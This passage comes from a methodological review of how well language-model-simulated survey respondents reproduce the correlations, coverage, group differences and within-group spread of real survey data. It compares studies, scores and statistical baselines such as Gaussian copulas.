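| Two halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

For relationships between questions, persona prompting matched the human pattern better, while OpinionGPT had the smaller RMSE. These differences are small compared with the gap between either method and the human data. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate weights for each group may let the groups diverge unrealistically, whereas persona prompting uses one model for all of them.

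These are group-level correlations, calculated across the ten groups' average answers. Williams and colleagues sampled every answer independently, so they had no complete simulated respondents to analyse. The group-level correlations in the human data were very strong, with a typical size of about 0.78. This estimate comes from the shuffled RMSE of 0.849, given that shuffling ten averages produces chance correlations with a standard deviation of 1/3 (0.78² + 0.33² ≈ 0.849²). By comparison, the average correlation between two issues was 0.15 in Baldassarri and Gelman's data on individuals.

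The 175 ordered questions form 15,225 pairs, but every correlation comes from the same ten groups, so the pairs contain far less independent information than 15,225 separate measurements would. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses pattern correlation under an older name, the Mantel statistic, and tests it by repeatedly shuffling the rows and columns of one matrix in the same way. A builder should likewise look at the whole range of shuffled scores, because their average does not show how high a score can get by chance.

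### Shuffling answers within a cell

Kumagae and Kaneko prove that the pattern score of Williams and colleagues does not depend on how individuals combine their answers. Suppose a researcher randomly shuffles the answers to each question separately among the simulated respondents in one cell. Each question's average in that cell stays the same. The correlations across cells depend only on these averages, so the score does not change. For the same reason, shuffling the human data this way within cells gives a score of exactly 1 against the original data.

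On the American part of the World Values Survey, a generator that drew each answer independently from the human shares in each cell scored 0.994, almost as high as the 0.995 for two halves of the human data. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.55. Kumagae and Kaneko accept the score as a measure of differences between groups, but not as a substitute for comparing respondents.

The remedy is to calculate the same two scores from linked responses, so that independent draws from the overall shares have a pattern correlation near zero. Williams and colleagues note that their framework allows this if the model answers the whole questionnaire as one respondent, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

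### The respondent coverage gap

Even person-level correlations compare only two questions at a time. Total variation over combinations compares complete sets of answers, but it is useless for long surveys. Two samples of 1,000 real people who each answered 100 questions will probably have no complete set of answers in common, which would make their total variation 100%, the worst possible score.

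Kumagae and Kaneko avoid this by measuring how similar two respondents are. Their distance is the average difference between the respondents' answers. On an ordered question, the difference is a fraction of the scale's length. On other questions, it is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they are not. Kumagae and Kaneko then define

respondent coverage gap = D(human → simulated) / D(human → other humans),

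off-support ratio = D(simulated → human) / D(human → other humans),

where D(A → B) is the 95th percentile of the distances from each member of A to the nearest member of B.

Both ratios should be about 1 if the simulated respondents are as realistic as a second human sample of the same size. A coverage gap above 1 means some real people have no close counterpart in the simulation. An off-support ratio above 1 means some simulated respondents are unlike any real person in the sample. If the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the simulated respondents cluster around typical people and leave out the others, a failure Kumagae and Kaneko call contraction.

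Six language models were tested on 100 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). Survey respondents were grouped into cells by up to eight shared background traits, and keeping only cells with at least 100 people left 730 for the WVS and 603 for the ANES. Each model generated 100 simulated respondents per cell, one answer at a time, with up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

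For comparison, the study fitted three generators that don't use a language model to the human answers in each cell. "Marginals" draws each answer independently, based on the share of people who gave it. A latent class model divides people into two types and draws answers independently from each type's shares. A Gaussian copula reproduces the overall shares and models the correlations between pairs of questions.

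| Generator | Coverage gap: WVS | Coverage gap: ANES | Coverage gap after calibration: WVS | Coverage gap after calibration: ANES | Off-support ratio: WVS | Off-support ratio: ANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 1.150 | 1.232 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 1.126 | 1.178 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 1.145 | 1.217 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
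| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 1.137 | 1.194 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.140 | 1.202 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 1.147 | 1.198 | 0.722 | 0.853 |
| Marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 | | | 0.989 | 1.078 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | 1.143 | | | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | | | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| A second human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 | | | 1.001 | 1.002 |

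All six models did worse than Marginals on both surveys. Gemini, Gemma and Llama showed contraction on both. The other three produced respondents unlike any real person on the ANES, but did not noticeably do so on the WVS.

Much of the models' deficit came from wrong answer shares rather than from how they combine answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko calibrated every question to the human shares in each cell, all six models did slightly better than Marginals. The calibrated models closed 7% to 27% of the gap between Marginals and the copula on the WVS, and 11% to 45% on the ANES. The models' answers therefore seem to contain some realistic dependence between questions, but much less than the copula gets from pairwise correlations.

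Per-question scores could not have shown this. On the WVS, the calibrated models, the three other generators and a second human sample all had average Jensen–Shannon distances between 0.08 and 0.11 from the human shares, but their coverage gaps ranged from 1.00 to 1.16.

#### Robustness

Kumagae and Kaneko varied several settings on a subset of 41 WVS cells and 37 ANES cells, without calibration.

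| Change | Effect on the coverage gap |
|---|---|
| Temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 | At most 0.033 for any model |
| GPT-5.4 nano with high reasoning effort instead of none | From 1.270 to 1.213 on the WVS, and from 1.390 to 1.253 on the ANES |
| GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.4 nano | From 1.270 to 1.199 on the WVS, and from 1.390 to 1.262 on the ANES |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Flash-Lite | From 1.218 to 1.238 on the WVS, and from 1.356 to 1.250 on the ANES |
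| All earlier answers in the prompt instead of up to three | Lower in all 12 combinations of model and survey |

On these cells, Marginals scored 1.161 for the WVS and 1.266 for the ANES. Reasoning effort or a larger model brought some ANES scores slightly below the Marginals score. Including all earlier answers helped most clearly, lowering Gemma's score to 1.113 on the WVS and Llama's to 1.156 on the ANES, both significantly better than Marginals. This makes sense because all simulated respondents in a cell have the same traits, so nearly all dependence within the cell has to come from earlier answers. No setting brought any model below the copula, which scored 1.040 on the WVS and 1.086 on the ANES.

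Simulating more respondents did not solve the problem either. With 10,000 simulated respondents per cell instead of 100, the three open-weight models in this test still had coverage gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the WVS, while Marginals reached 1.003. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that these models would need at least 500,000 respondents per cell to reach 1.

The choice of percentile matters more. If the score uses the median distance instead of the 95th percentile, Gemini, Gemma and Llama do better than Marginals in five of their six results. These models cover typical people well, and the median depends little on the people they leave out. Human respondents also skip more questions than simulated ones, which could have inflated the coverage gap. Removing answers from the simulated respondents to imitate this reduced the gap by at most 0.05, and every model still did worse than Marginals.

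The two larger models are no longer the newest, so these results don't show what current models could do. But scale alone may not help. In Bang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol had more excess correlation across subjects than the two smaller models.

#### What coverage leaves out

The coverage gap depends on whether a real person has a close simulated counterpart, but hardly on how many. A simulation in which half the people are libertarians could have a coverage gap near 1 even if libertarians make up only a tenth of the real population. Energy distance, which Bang and colleagues calculate within each party, takes these frequencies into account. It equals

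2 × average distance between a simulated and a real respondent − average distance between two simulated respondents − average distance between two real respondents,

and is zero only if the two joint distributions are identical. Neither score shows which questions or associations are wrong, so a builder still needs the correlation matrices to find the cause of a poor result.

Coverage gaps are comparable only between simulated samples of the same size, because larger samples contain closer neighbours. With 10,000 respondents per cell, the copula's coverage gap on the WVS fell to 0.847, but this does not mean that its simulated respondents are more realistic than real ones.

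### Four reference points

Any of these scores means little until the builder knows what real people and simple generators would get. Four reference populations cover the range.

#### A second human sample

Two perfect samples of the same population still differ by chance, so the error between two human samples is the best score a simulation can realistically reach. For weakly related answers, the RMSE between the correlations in two samples of n people each is about √(2/n), which is 0.14 for samples of 100 and 0.045 for samples of 1,000. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) gives an expected Frobenius error of about 0.2 between two groups of humans for correlations among five personality factors.

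Chance lowers pattern correlation too. If the true correlations vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation s, the expected pattern correlation between two human samples of n people is about

s² / (s² + 1/n).

With s = 0.1, this is 0.50 for samples of 100 and 0.91 for samples of 1,000. The two halves of the World Values Survey reached 0.999 because each group's average came from many people.

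In small samples, a simulation can score higher than the second human sample by exaggerating correlations. If a model doubles every correlation, chance errors distort its pattern less. With 100 simulated and 100 real respondents, its expected pattern correlation is then 0.63, compared with 0.50 without the doubling. This may help explain why the best language models in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study scored 0.78 for pattern against 100 employees, while other samples of 100 real people averaged 0.73.

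The second sample must be the same size as the simulated one and contain none of the people in the sample used for scoring. *The Illusion of Debiasing* meets both conditions by drawing 200 people and splitting them into two groups of 100. It repeats this 1,000 times, which shows how much the human score varies.

#### Shuffled human answers

Randomly shuffling the answers to each question among all the real respondents preserves the share who gave each answer but removes the associations between questions. Scoring the shuffled data gives the score of a population with no structure. Shuffling only within groups keeps the associations due to differences between groups. In the two-party example, shuffling among everyone reduces the correlation from 0.49 to 0, while shuffling within each party reduces it to 0.37. A simulation that matches party crosstabs should therefore score better than the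 within-party shuffle.

#### Independent draws from the known shares

A builder without linked responses can still draw each answer independently from the tables available for building the population. If those tables break answers down by party, the builder should draw independently within each party. This generator uses the same survey data as the simulation, so any advantage the simulation has must come from the language model or the personas.

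*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) similarly compares the joint distribution of sex, age and province in a dataset of synthetic personas with two benchmarks. The first has the official shares for each trait but no association between the traits. The second is a million random draws from the official joint distribution, which shows the error due to chance alone.

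#### A Gaussian copula fitted to other people

To simulate a population with a Gaussian copula, the builder replaces each person's answers with normal scores based on the answers' ranks, then estimates the correlations between these scores. The builder then draws new sets of normal scores with those correlations and converts each score back into the answer at the same rank in the human data. If there are fewer people than questions, the estimated correlations are too noisy to use directly, so Kumagae and Kaneko use shrinkage, which pulls them towards zero.

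The copula shows how realistic a population can be when only its shares and pairwise correlations are correct. But it treats unordered options as if they were ranked, and it cannot represent most patterns among three or more answers. Its coverage gaps of 1.04 and 1.09 show that real people's answers have some structure it does not capture.

### Do fitted baselines have an unfair advantage?

Kumagae and Kaneko fitted their generators to the same people they used for scoring, while the language models received no human answers before calibration. A generator fitted this way can reproduce chance patterns in the sample as well as lasting features of the population.

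To test how much this mattered, they fitted the generators to 100 people and scored them against 100 others in cells with at least 200 people. On the WVS, the coverage gap rose from 1.156 to 1.165 for Marginals, from 1.108 to 1.128 for the latent class model and from 1.047 to 1.088 for the copula. The language models scored between 1.186 and 1.264. On the ANES, the copula's score improved from 1.120 to 1.109, but only because the smaller samples required a different treatment of missing answers. Every language model still did worse than every generator, except that Llama practically tied with Marginals on the ANES, at 1.273 and 1.272.

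Fitting the copula to other people's answers removes the unfair part of its advantage, but it still uses linked answers to the test questions. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore treat their generators as reference points for what access to human data makes possible, not as direct competitors. A builder with such data would not need a language model to answer those questions again.

The objection is weaker against independent draws, because they require only answer shares, which anyone calibrating a simulation already has. If a calibrated simulation scores no better than independent draws from the same shares, the language model has added nothing that the score measures.

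If no survey has asked a question, the builder has no human data to fit, and a language model may be the only generator available. The builder can still estimate how well the model is likely to perform by testing it on older questions, withholding the human answers from both the model and calibration, and scoring it against the four reference populations.

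## Checking how answers go together

A builder who has linked human responses and the four reference populations can compare the correlations between simulated answers with those between real ones. Most studies that do this find that simulated people's opinions are too strongly correlated. Others find them too weakly correlated, and the direction of the error depends largely on how the builder generated the answers.

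### Opinions on unrelated subjects

Bang and colleagues made the comparison on three American surveys. The first is the control group of an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces, in which 622 people answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second is the 2024 General Social Survey, from which they used 856 people's answers to 12 questions on subjects such as redistribution, abortion and civil liberties. The third is the control group of an experiment on framing, in which 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

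The researchers split each survey at random and simulated everyone in one half, using personas with six traits, including party and ideology. They ran Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 on all three surveys, and GPT-6.1 Sol on the policy survey. For each simulated population, they averaged the absolute correlations between questions on different subjects and divided the result by the same average for the human respondents.

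| Correlation across subjects, relative to human respondents | Five policy subjects | General Social Survey | Federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.73 | 2.36 | 1.58 |
| Gemma | 2.80 | 3.23 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.65 | | |
| Qwen, calibrated to toplines | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| Gemma, calibrated to toplines | 2.43 | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Independent draws from toplines | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
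| A second human sample | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.98 |

Before calibration, opinions on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated in the simulated populations as in real people. Answers to questions on the same subject, which are already correlated in real people, were 1.2 to 2.4 times as correlated. The models' main error was therefore to link subjects that most people treat separately, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Calibration made every answer share match the topline, but correlations between unrelated subjects were still 1.4 to 2.4 times as strong as in real people.

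A rough calculation turns these ratios into correlations. Bang and colleagues compared samples of about 155 people on the policy survey, and in samples that size, independently drawn answers have chance correlations with an average size of √(2/(π × 155)) = 0.064. Since this was 37% of the human figure, real answers on different subjects had an average correlation of about 0.17. By the same calculation, the averages for the uncalibrated models were about 0.30 for Qwen, 0.48 for Gemma and 0.80 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At 0.80, an answer about taxes accounts for almost two-thirds (0.80 squared) of the variation in answers about veterans' care.

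### Missing dimensions of opinion

Barrie and Cerina gave 28 language models personas with demographic traits and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey. They resampled the survey's respondents and filled in missing answers several times to allow for chance in the human figures. Simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than real ones, both in the first principal component's share of the variation and in effective dependence.

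Barrie and Cerina also checked whether the simulated answers vary along the same dimensions as the human ones. They took the dimensions from the human data and measured how the simulated answers spread along them. The simulations overemphasised the leading dimension and lacked some of the secondary structure.

Suppose a survey has five economic questions and five moral ones, and real answers correlate at 0.5 within each group and 0.2 between groups. The leading dimension, on which all ten answers rise or fall together, accounts for 40% of the variation. A second dimension, which separates people who score high on one group from people who score high on the other, accounts for 20%. If a simulation raises the correlations between groups to 0.5 as well, the leading dimension accounts for 55% and the second for only 5%. The simulated population would then have too few people who are liberal on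 economic questions and conservative on moral ones, or the reverse.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar loss outside the United States. They drew 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey, built a persona from each person's recorded attributes, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions. They measured the number of dimensions with the participation ratio, which for standardised answers to J questions equals

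J / (1 + (J − 1) × average squared correlation).

The ratio equals J, the number of questions, when no answers are correlated, and 1 when all are perfectly correlated. It was 9.67 for human answers, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These ratios imply a typical correlation between answers to two questions of about 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) found too little variety among simulated philosophers, and validated the finding against a survey of 1,785 respondents. According to the study's project page, it used 277 real philosophers' profiles and seven models. Shi and Haupt attribute the problem partly to the models treating specialists in a field as if they held very similar views. If every simulated ethicist gives the same set of answers, specialism makes the answers to different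 questions correlated. Bang and colleagues note that the simulated philosophers' answers correlated too strongly across questions. Direct preference optimisation, a method of tuning a model on pairs of better and worse answers, only partly helped.

Simulated answers usually err by fitting together too neatly, so statistics that researchers normally welcome can mislead. A high Cronbach's alpha or a clean set of dimensions is a good sign when people answer a questionnaire, but *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends treating a simulated structure cleaner than the human one as a failure. It also describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it. A regression on the simulated answers gave too much weight to attitudes and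 too little to people's social networks, which accounted for most of the association in the human data.

### Why correlations come out too strong or too weak

The earlier formula linking individual and group-level correlations shows how both errors arise. If each group consists of the people who fit one persona, and the persona explains the same share s of the variation in two answers, the formula becomes

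correlation = s × r_between + (1 − s) × r_within,

where r_between is the correlation between the personas' average answers, and r_within is the correlation that remains among people who fit the same persona.

Suchecki and Florès estimated s, the share of variation in answers that the persona explains, at 19% for real people, 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini. They call the models' higher shares over-determination. Noise in the human answers accounts for only part of the gap. Even if half of the human variation were noise, the persona would explain only 38% of the rest.

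Suppose that r_between is 0.5 for both people and models, and that r_within is 0.1 for people. The human correlation is then 0.19 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.18. If a model had the human s of 0.19 but its builder drew each answer independently, r_within would be zero and the correlation would fall to 0.10. With Gemini's s of 0.70, the correlation would be 0.35 even with independent draws. A simulated correlation can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the increase from personas that fix the answer is larger than the decrease from independent draws.

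Suchecki and Florès also examined which parts of the persona the models relied on. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the next most influential one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions. Withholding the three dominant attributes removed about half of the variation that the persona explained. If one attribute drives the answers to several questions, those answers will correlate even when the model generates each one separately.

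The same models can produce either error. In one of Bang and colleagues' comparisons, the prompt contained only a short life story, with no statement of the person's party or ideology. The model had written the story before the researchers matched it to a respondent. After calibration to toplines, correlations across subjects were between 0.16 and 0.68 times the human figure, depending on the survey and model. The lowest value, for Gemma on federal spending, equals the value for independent draws in the table above, so those life stories created almost no connection between answers.

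The two errors can also cancel out. In the two-party example, personas that state only a party, combined with random draws from the real shares, gave a correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.49. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 makes each party more united. The shares saying yes remain 60% and 50% to the nearest percentage point, while the share saying yes to both rises to the correct 42% and the correlation to 0.49, so the whole joint distribution of the two answers looks right. But party A's support for the two options is 94% and 85% instead of 90% and 80%, and party B's is 26% and 15% instead of 30% and 20%. The answers are also still unrelated within each party, where the true correlation is 0.19.

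A builder can detect this by removing the differences between personas, for instance by subtracting each group's average answer, and then recalculating the correlations. Here, that leaves a correlation of 0.19 in the human data and none in the simulation. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for persona traits in this way, constraint fell far more among simulated respondents than among real ones, which suggests that demographic traits explain much more of the connection between opinions in the simulations than in real people.

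### Several simulated people in one request

Correlations can also come from a decision about cost. A builder can save on model fees by asking for many simulated respondents at once, and some published studies have requested thirty to fifty. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, tested how this changes the results. (This is Thomas Robinson, not the author of the 1950 paper on ecological correlations.)

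He took 2,000 people in 20 countries from the European Social Survey and had Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 19 questions for each person. Each request covered either one person or ten, and everything else stayed the same, including the three examples of real people's answers in each prompt. He subtracted each country's average before calculating the correlations, so that differences between countries could not create them.

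| Population | Average strength of correlation | Average error per pair of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one person per request | 0.360 | 0.183 |
| Qwen, ten people per request | 0.459 | 0.278 |
| Llama, one person per request | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Llama, ten people per request | 0.596 | 0.415 |
| No correlations at all | 0 | 0.193 |
| Real people | 0.193 | |

Putting ten people in a request increased the error by about half for Qwen and more than doubled it for Llama. Even with one person per request, the simulated correlations were nearly twice as strong as those in real people. Their average error was barely lower than the average strength of the human correlations, which is the error a population with no correlations would have.

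The simulated answers largely reproduced the pattern of which questions were most closely related. In a repeat of the experiment, the pattern correlation with the human data was about 0.80 when each request simulated one person, and 0.79 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama when each request simulated ten. When Robinson multiplied all the correlations by the single factor that best fitted the human data, the average error fell to about 0.10 in every case. This shows that most of the error caused by simulating several people in one request is in the strength of the correlations. Someone building a simulated population cannot normally make this adjustment, because choosing the factor requires the human answers.

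For Qwen, putting ten people in each request instead of one reduced the average error in the distribution of answers to each question from 12.7% to 11.5% of the scale, but made the correlations worse. A builder who checked only answer shares would therefore have wrongly preferred the larger requests.

To test whether earlier people's answers cause the problem, Robinson supplied the answers of nine people and had each model generate only the tenth. All ten had identical profiles. In one version, people with a higher body mass index sat more. In the other, he re-paired the same values so that people with a higher index sat less. Among the generated people, the correlation between the two variables was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second for Qwen, and 0.84 and −0.33 for Llama. The profiles and the distribution of each variable were the same in both versions, so the pairing of earlier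 answers must have changed the correlation. The models continue the pattern in the earlier answers, including any pattern they generated themselves.

In a separate comparison, Robinson used larger requests and four other model versions. The median strength of correlation was 0.13 among real people, 0.48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and between 0.64 and 0.70 for three open-weight models. Claude answered for fifty people per request and the others for twenty, so these figures are not a fair way to rank the models.

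In some of his older runs with Llama, the average correlation over three pairs of questions was 0.62 with ten people per request and 0.06 with one. The human figure was 0.19, so the procedure can move the result too far in either direction. Those runs also reused the same random seed for every request and changed some of the examples, which may have contributed. A builder who reports only the model and the persona therefore leaves out part of what determines the correlations.

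### Overall scores and a generator without a language model

The studies described so far compare simulated correlations directly with human ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead combined several properties into one score and tested how well a simple statistical generator would do. Their human data come from the Lithuanian employee survey mentioned earlier, which dates from March and April 2020 and covers work performance, attitudes towards change, engagement with change and engagement with work. In August 2026 they published results for 37 language models, each answering for 100 of the employees.

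Their Psychometric Similarity Score runs from 0 to 1 and is a weighted average of five parts.

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the answer shares | 25% |
| Pattern correlation between the simulated and human correlation matrices | 25% |
| Similarity of Cronbach's alpha on the questions about attitudes towards change | 20% |
| Similarity of an indirect effect, in which attitudes towards change affect performance through engagement with work | 20% |
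| Whether differences between demographic groups have the right direction and size | 10% |

The full correlation matrix contributes only a quarter of the score, and that part would not fall if every correlation were doubled. The parts for alpha and the indirect effect would usually reflect such an error, but they cover only a few of the possible relationships.

The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted to the 163 employees whom the models did not simulate scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 they did simulate scored 0.89. The copula had an advantage because those 163 employees were also part of the data used for scoring, but it matched the best language model without using the meaning of the questions.

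In October, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė extended the comparison to 47 text-generating models, including eleven newer ones, and the 14 decision models described earlier. In five of the ten product lines whose successive releases they compared, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain. It did not score higher by that much in any line, so better general ability had not made these models better simulated respondents. Of the 47 text-generating models, 33 had a better pattern of correlations than any decision model, which fits the fact that only the text-generating models could take their earlier answers into account.

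Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė limited the human data to the 100 employees whom the models simulated, a different group of 100 real employees scored below the best models. With samples this small, the score cannot show whether a good model's answers are more or less realistic than those of real people.

Other tests showed a clearer difference between simulated and real respondents. In the August study, a simple classifier could tell each model's respondents from real ones almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers also trained a regression on simulated employees and used it to predict outcomes for real ones. Its average R² was −0.14, which means it was less accurate than predicting the average outcome for everyone. A regression trained on real employees had an R² of 0.28.

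The simulated employees also showed relationships that do not exist. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven possible indirect effects that were absent in the human data, and the models produced statistically significant effects for four of them. Excess correlation can cause this. Suppose that attitudes correlate at 0.3 with both engagement and performance, while engagement and performance correlate at 0.09. Once attitudes are taken into account, engagement has no relationship with performance, so the indirect effect is zero. If a simulation raises all three correlations to 0.5, the indirect effect becomes

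0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.17.

An analyst would then conclude that improving attitudes raises performance by making employees more engaged, although the human data contain no sign of this.

### Tuning on single questions and on complete questionnaires

None of these models had been trained on survey answers to the questions. Huang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether tuning corrects the relationships between answers as well as the share of people giving each answer. They used 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 questions from TALIS, an international survey of teachers, about confidence in their own teaching.

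The researchers tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B in two ways. In single-question tuning, each example contained a respondent's background and one answer, and the model later answered every question separately. In sequential tuning, the model also saw the respondent's earlier answers, both in training and when generating new respondents. They tested both methods on new questions, new countries, and new questions in new countries. With two surveys and two models, this gave 12 comparisons.

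For each survey, the table gives the range of average errors across the six comparisons. The last two columns use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. "Combinations" are complete sets of answers to the questions on one topic, such as one type of value.

| Survey and method | Error in Cronbach's alpha | Error in answer shares | Error in combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, no tuning | 0.40–0.63 | 0.075–0.110 | 0.124–0.201 |
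| Values, single questions | 0.36–0.50 | 0.013–0.046 | 0.037–0.072 |
| Values, sequential | 0.08–0.13 | 0.044–0.090 | 0.047–0.102 |
| Teachers, no tuning | 0.79–0.82 | 0.061–0.150 | 0.296–0.486 |
| Teachers, single questions | 0.64–0.83 | 0.012–0.023 | 0.144–0.174 |
| Teachers, sequential | 0.08–0.12 | 0.015–0.036 | 0.034–0.075 |

Single-question tuning made the shares much more accurate but left alpha far too low. For Ministral on the teacher survey, it cut the error in shares by a factor of six to nine, while the error in alpha rose slightly in all three tests. Human alpha cannot exceed 1, so an average alpha error of 0.83 means simulated alpha averaged 0.17 at most. Teachers who were confident about one aspect of their work were usually confident about others, but the simulated teachers' answers were almost unrelated to one another.

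Sequential tuning reduced the error in alpha to about 0.1, but it usually made the shares less accurate. It gave more realistic combinations of answers than single-question tuning in all six comparisons on the teacher survey, but less realistic ones in all six on the values survey.

Single-question tuning leaves the total correlation as error, which may explain the difference between the surveys. The teacher survey has four closely related questions on each topic, so ignoring their connections adds a lot of error. On the values survey, most topics have only two questions, and the connections are weaker. There, sequential tuning added more error by making the shares worse than it removed by improving the connections. A builder who needs average scores on a scale might still prefer the sequential model for values, because its alpha is more accurate, but a builder who needs the proportion of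 people giving particular combinations of answers might not.

Sequential tuning uses linked responses, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn the connections between answers when its training data contain them. It is not evidence that a model would learn them from marginals.

### Stating correlations and producing them

A model may be able to predict one opinion from another without giving that association the right weight when it simulates a respondent. Ma and Powell tested this predictive ability directly in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* They asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on subjects from climate change to guns. They then told GPT-4o that a person had given a particular answer to one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and all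 five possible answers to the first, which let them calculate the correlation implied by its predictions for each of the 2,016 pairs.

The implied correlations closely followed the human ones, with a pattern correlation of 0.80. The figure was still 0.77 for pairs with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o was not simply matching statements with similar wording. Hommel and Arslan likewise report in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales* that models can infer how psychological questions correlate from their text alone.

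GPT-4o's correlations were much too strong. Human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, with most near the middle of that range, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. Part of the difference comes from asking for a single best guess at a temperature near zero. Suppose that a person's answer to one statement only slightly shifts their likely answer to another. For first answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the model might predict 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. These lists have a correlation of 0.95 because the predictions leave out everyone who departs from the tendency. Ma and Powell tried repeated sampling and asking for probabilities, but neither added much variation.

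Robinson asked Llama 3.3 70B both to state the correlations between survey questions and to answer the questions as simulated people. The average correlation across three pairs of questions was 0.18 among real people, about 0.28 when the model stated the correlations, and 0.70 when it simulated respondents. Simulating fifty people in each request probably inflated the 0.70 figure, and some of the correlation matrices the model stated were mathematically impossible.

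A model can state the correlation between two opinions with only a general sense of how strongly they are related. To reproduce that correlation in a simulated population, it must also generate the right number of exceptions, such as people who want strict limits on guns but oppose action on climate change. A model that gives every persona its most fitting answer leaves those people out, even if it could estimate how common they are.

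## Checking differences between and within groups

People with unusual combinations of opinions often disagree with their own party or social group, so a simulation that leaves them out also misrepresents those groups. In September 2026, Chapekis and colleagues at Pew Research Center published a test using digital twins of people in Pew's survey panel. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) explain in *Necessary for What?* that a language model received each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then completed new questionnaires as that person.

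The twins exaggerated differences between groups, gave some answers almost unanimously, and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a summary of earlier studies, Pew Research Center reports that AI estimates stereotype groups, understate disagreement, and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* comes from Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the answer. After four studies, Verasight concluded that synthetic samples can recover overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but still fail systematically in crosstabs.

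### Two errors behind a correct topline

These findings involve two separate quantities, the gap between groups' average answers and the spread of answers within each group. Suppose a population is split evenly between two parties, and everyone rates a policy from 1 to 5. In party A, 10% choose 1, 15% choose 2, 20% choose 3, 30% choose 4 and 25% choose 5. Party B has the same percentages in reverse order.

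The table compares these people with two simulations. In the exaggerated one, everyone in party A chooses 3, 4 or 5, and everyone in party B chooses 1, 2 or 3. In the flattened one, both parties answer exactly as the whole population does. All three populations have the same topline.

| Population | Party A's average | Party B's average | Gap | Standard deviation within each party | Variance share explained by party |
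|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.45 | 2.55 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 11% |
| Exaggerated | 4.15 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Flattened | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 1.36 | 0% |

The law of total variance explains why the gap and the spread change in opposite directions here. For an answer X and a grouping G,

Var(X) = Var(E[X | G]) + E[Var(X | G)].

A correct topline fixes the total variance, so if the differences between groups are too large, the spread within groups must be too small on average, and vice versa. When the topline is wrong, either error can occur alone. For example, giving every member of a party that party's average answer preserves the differences between parties but removes the spread within them.

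Yes-or-no questions cannot separate errors in the gap between groups from errors in the spread within them. If a share p of a group says yes, the group's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the spread adds no information beyond p. To measure the two separately, a builder needs questions with at least three ordered options.

### Parties that are too far apart and too united

Bang and colleagues measured both errors on the same three American surveys they used to compare correlations. The table shows each result before calibration, divided by the human value.

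| Model and survey | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Variance share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, five policy subjects | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, five policy subjects | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
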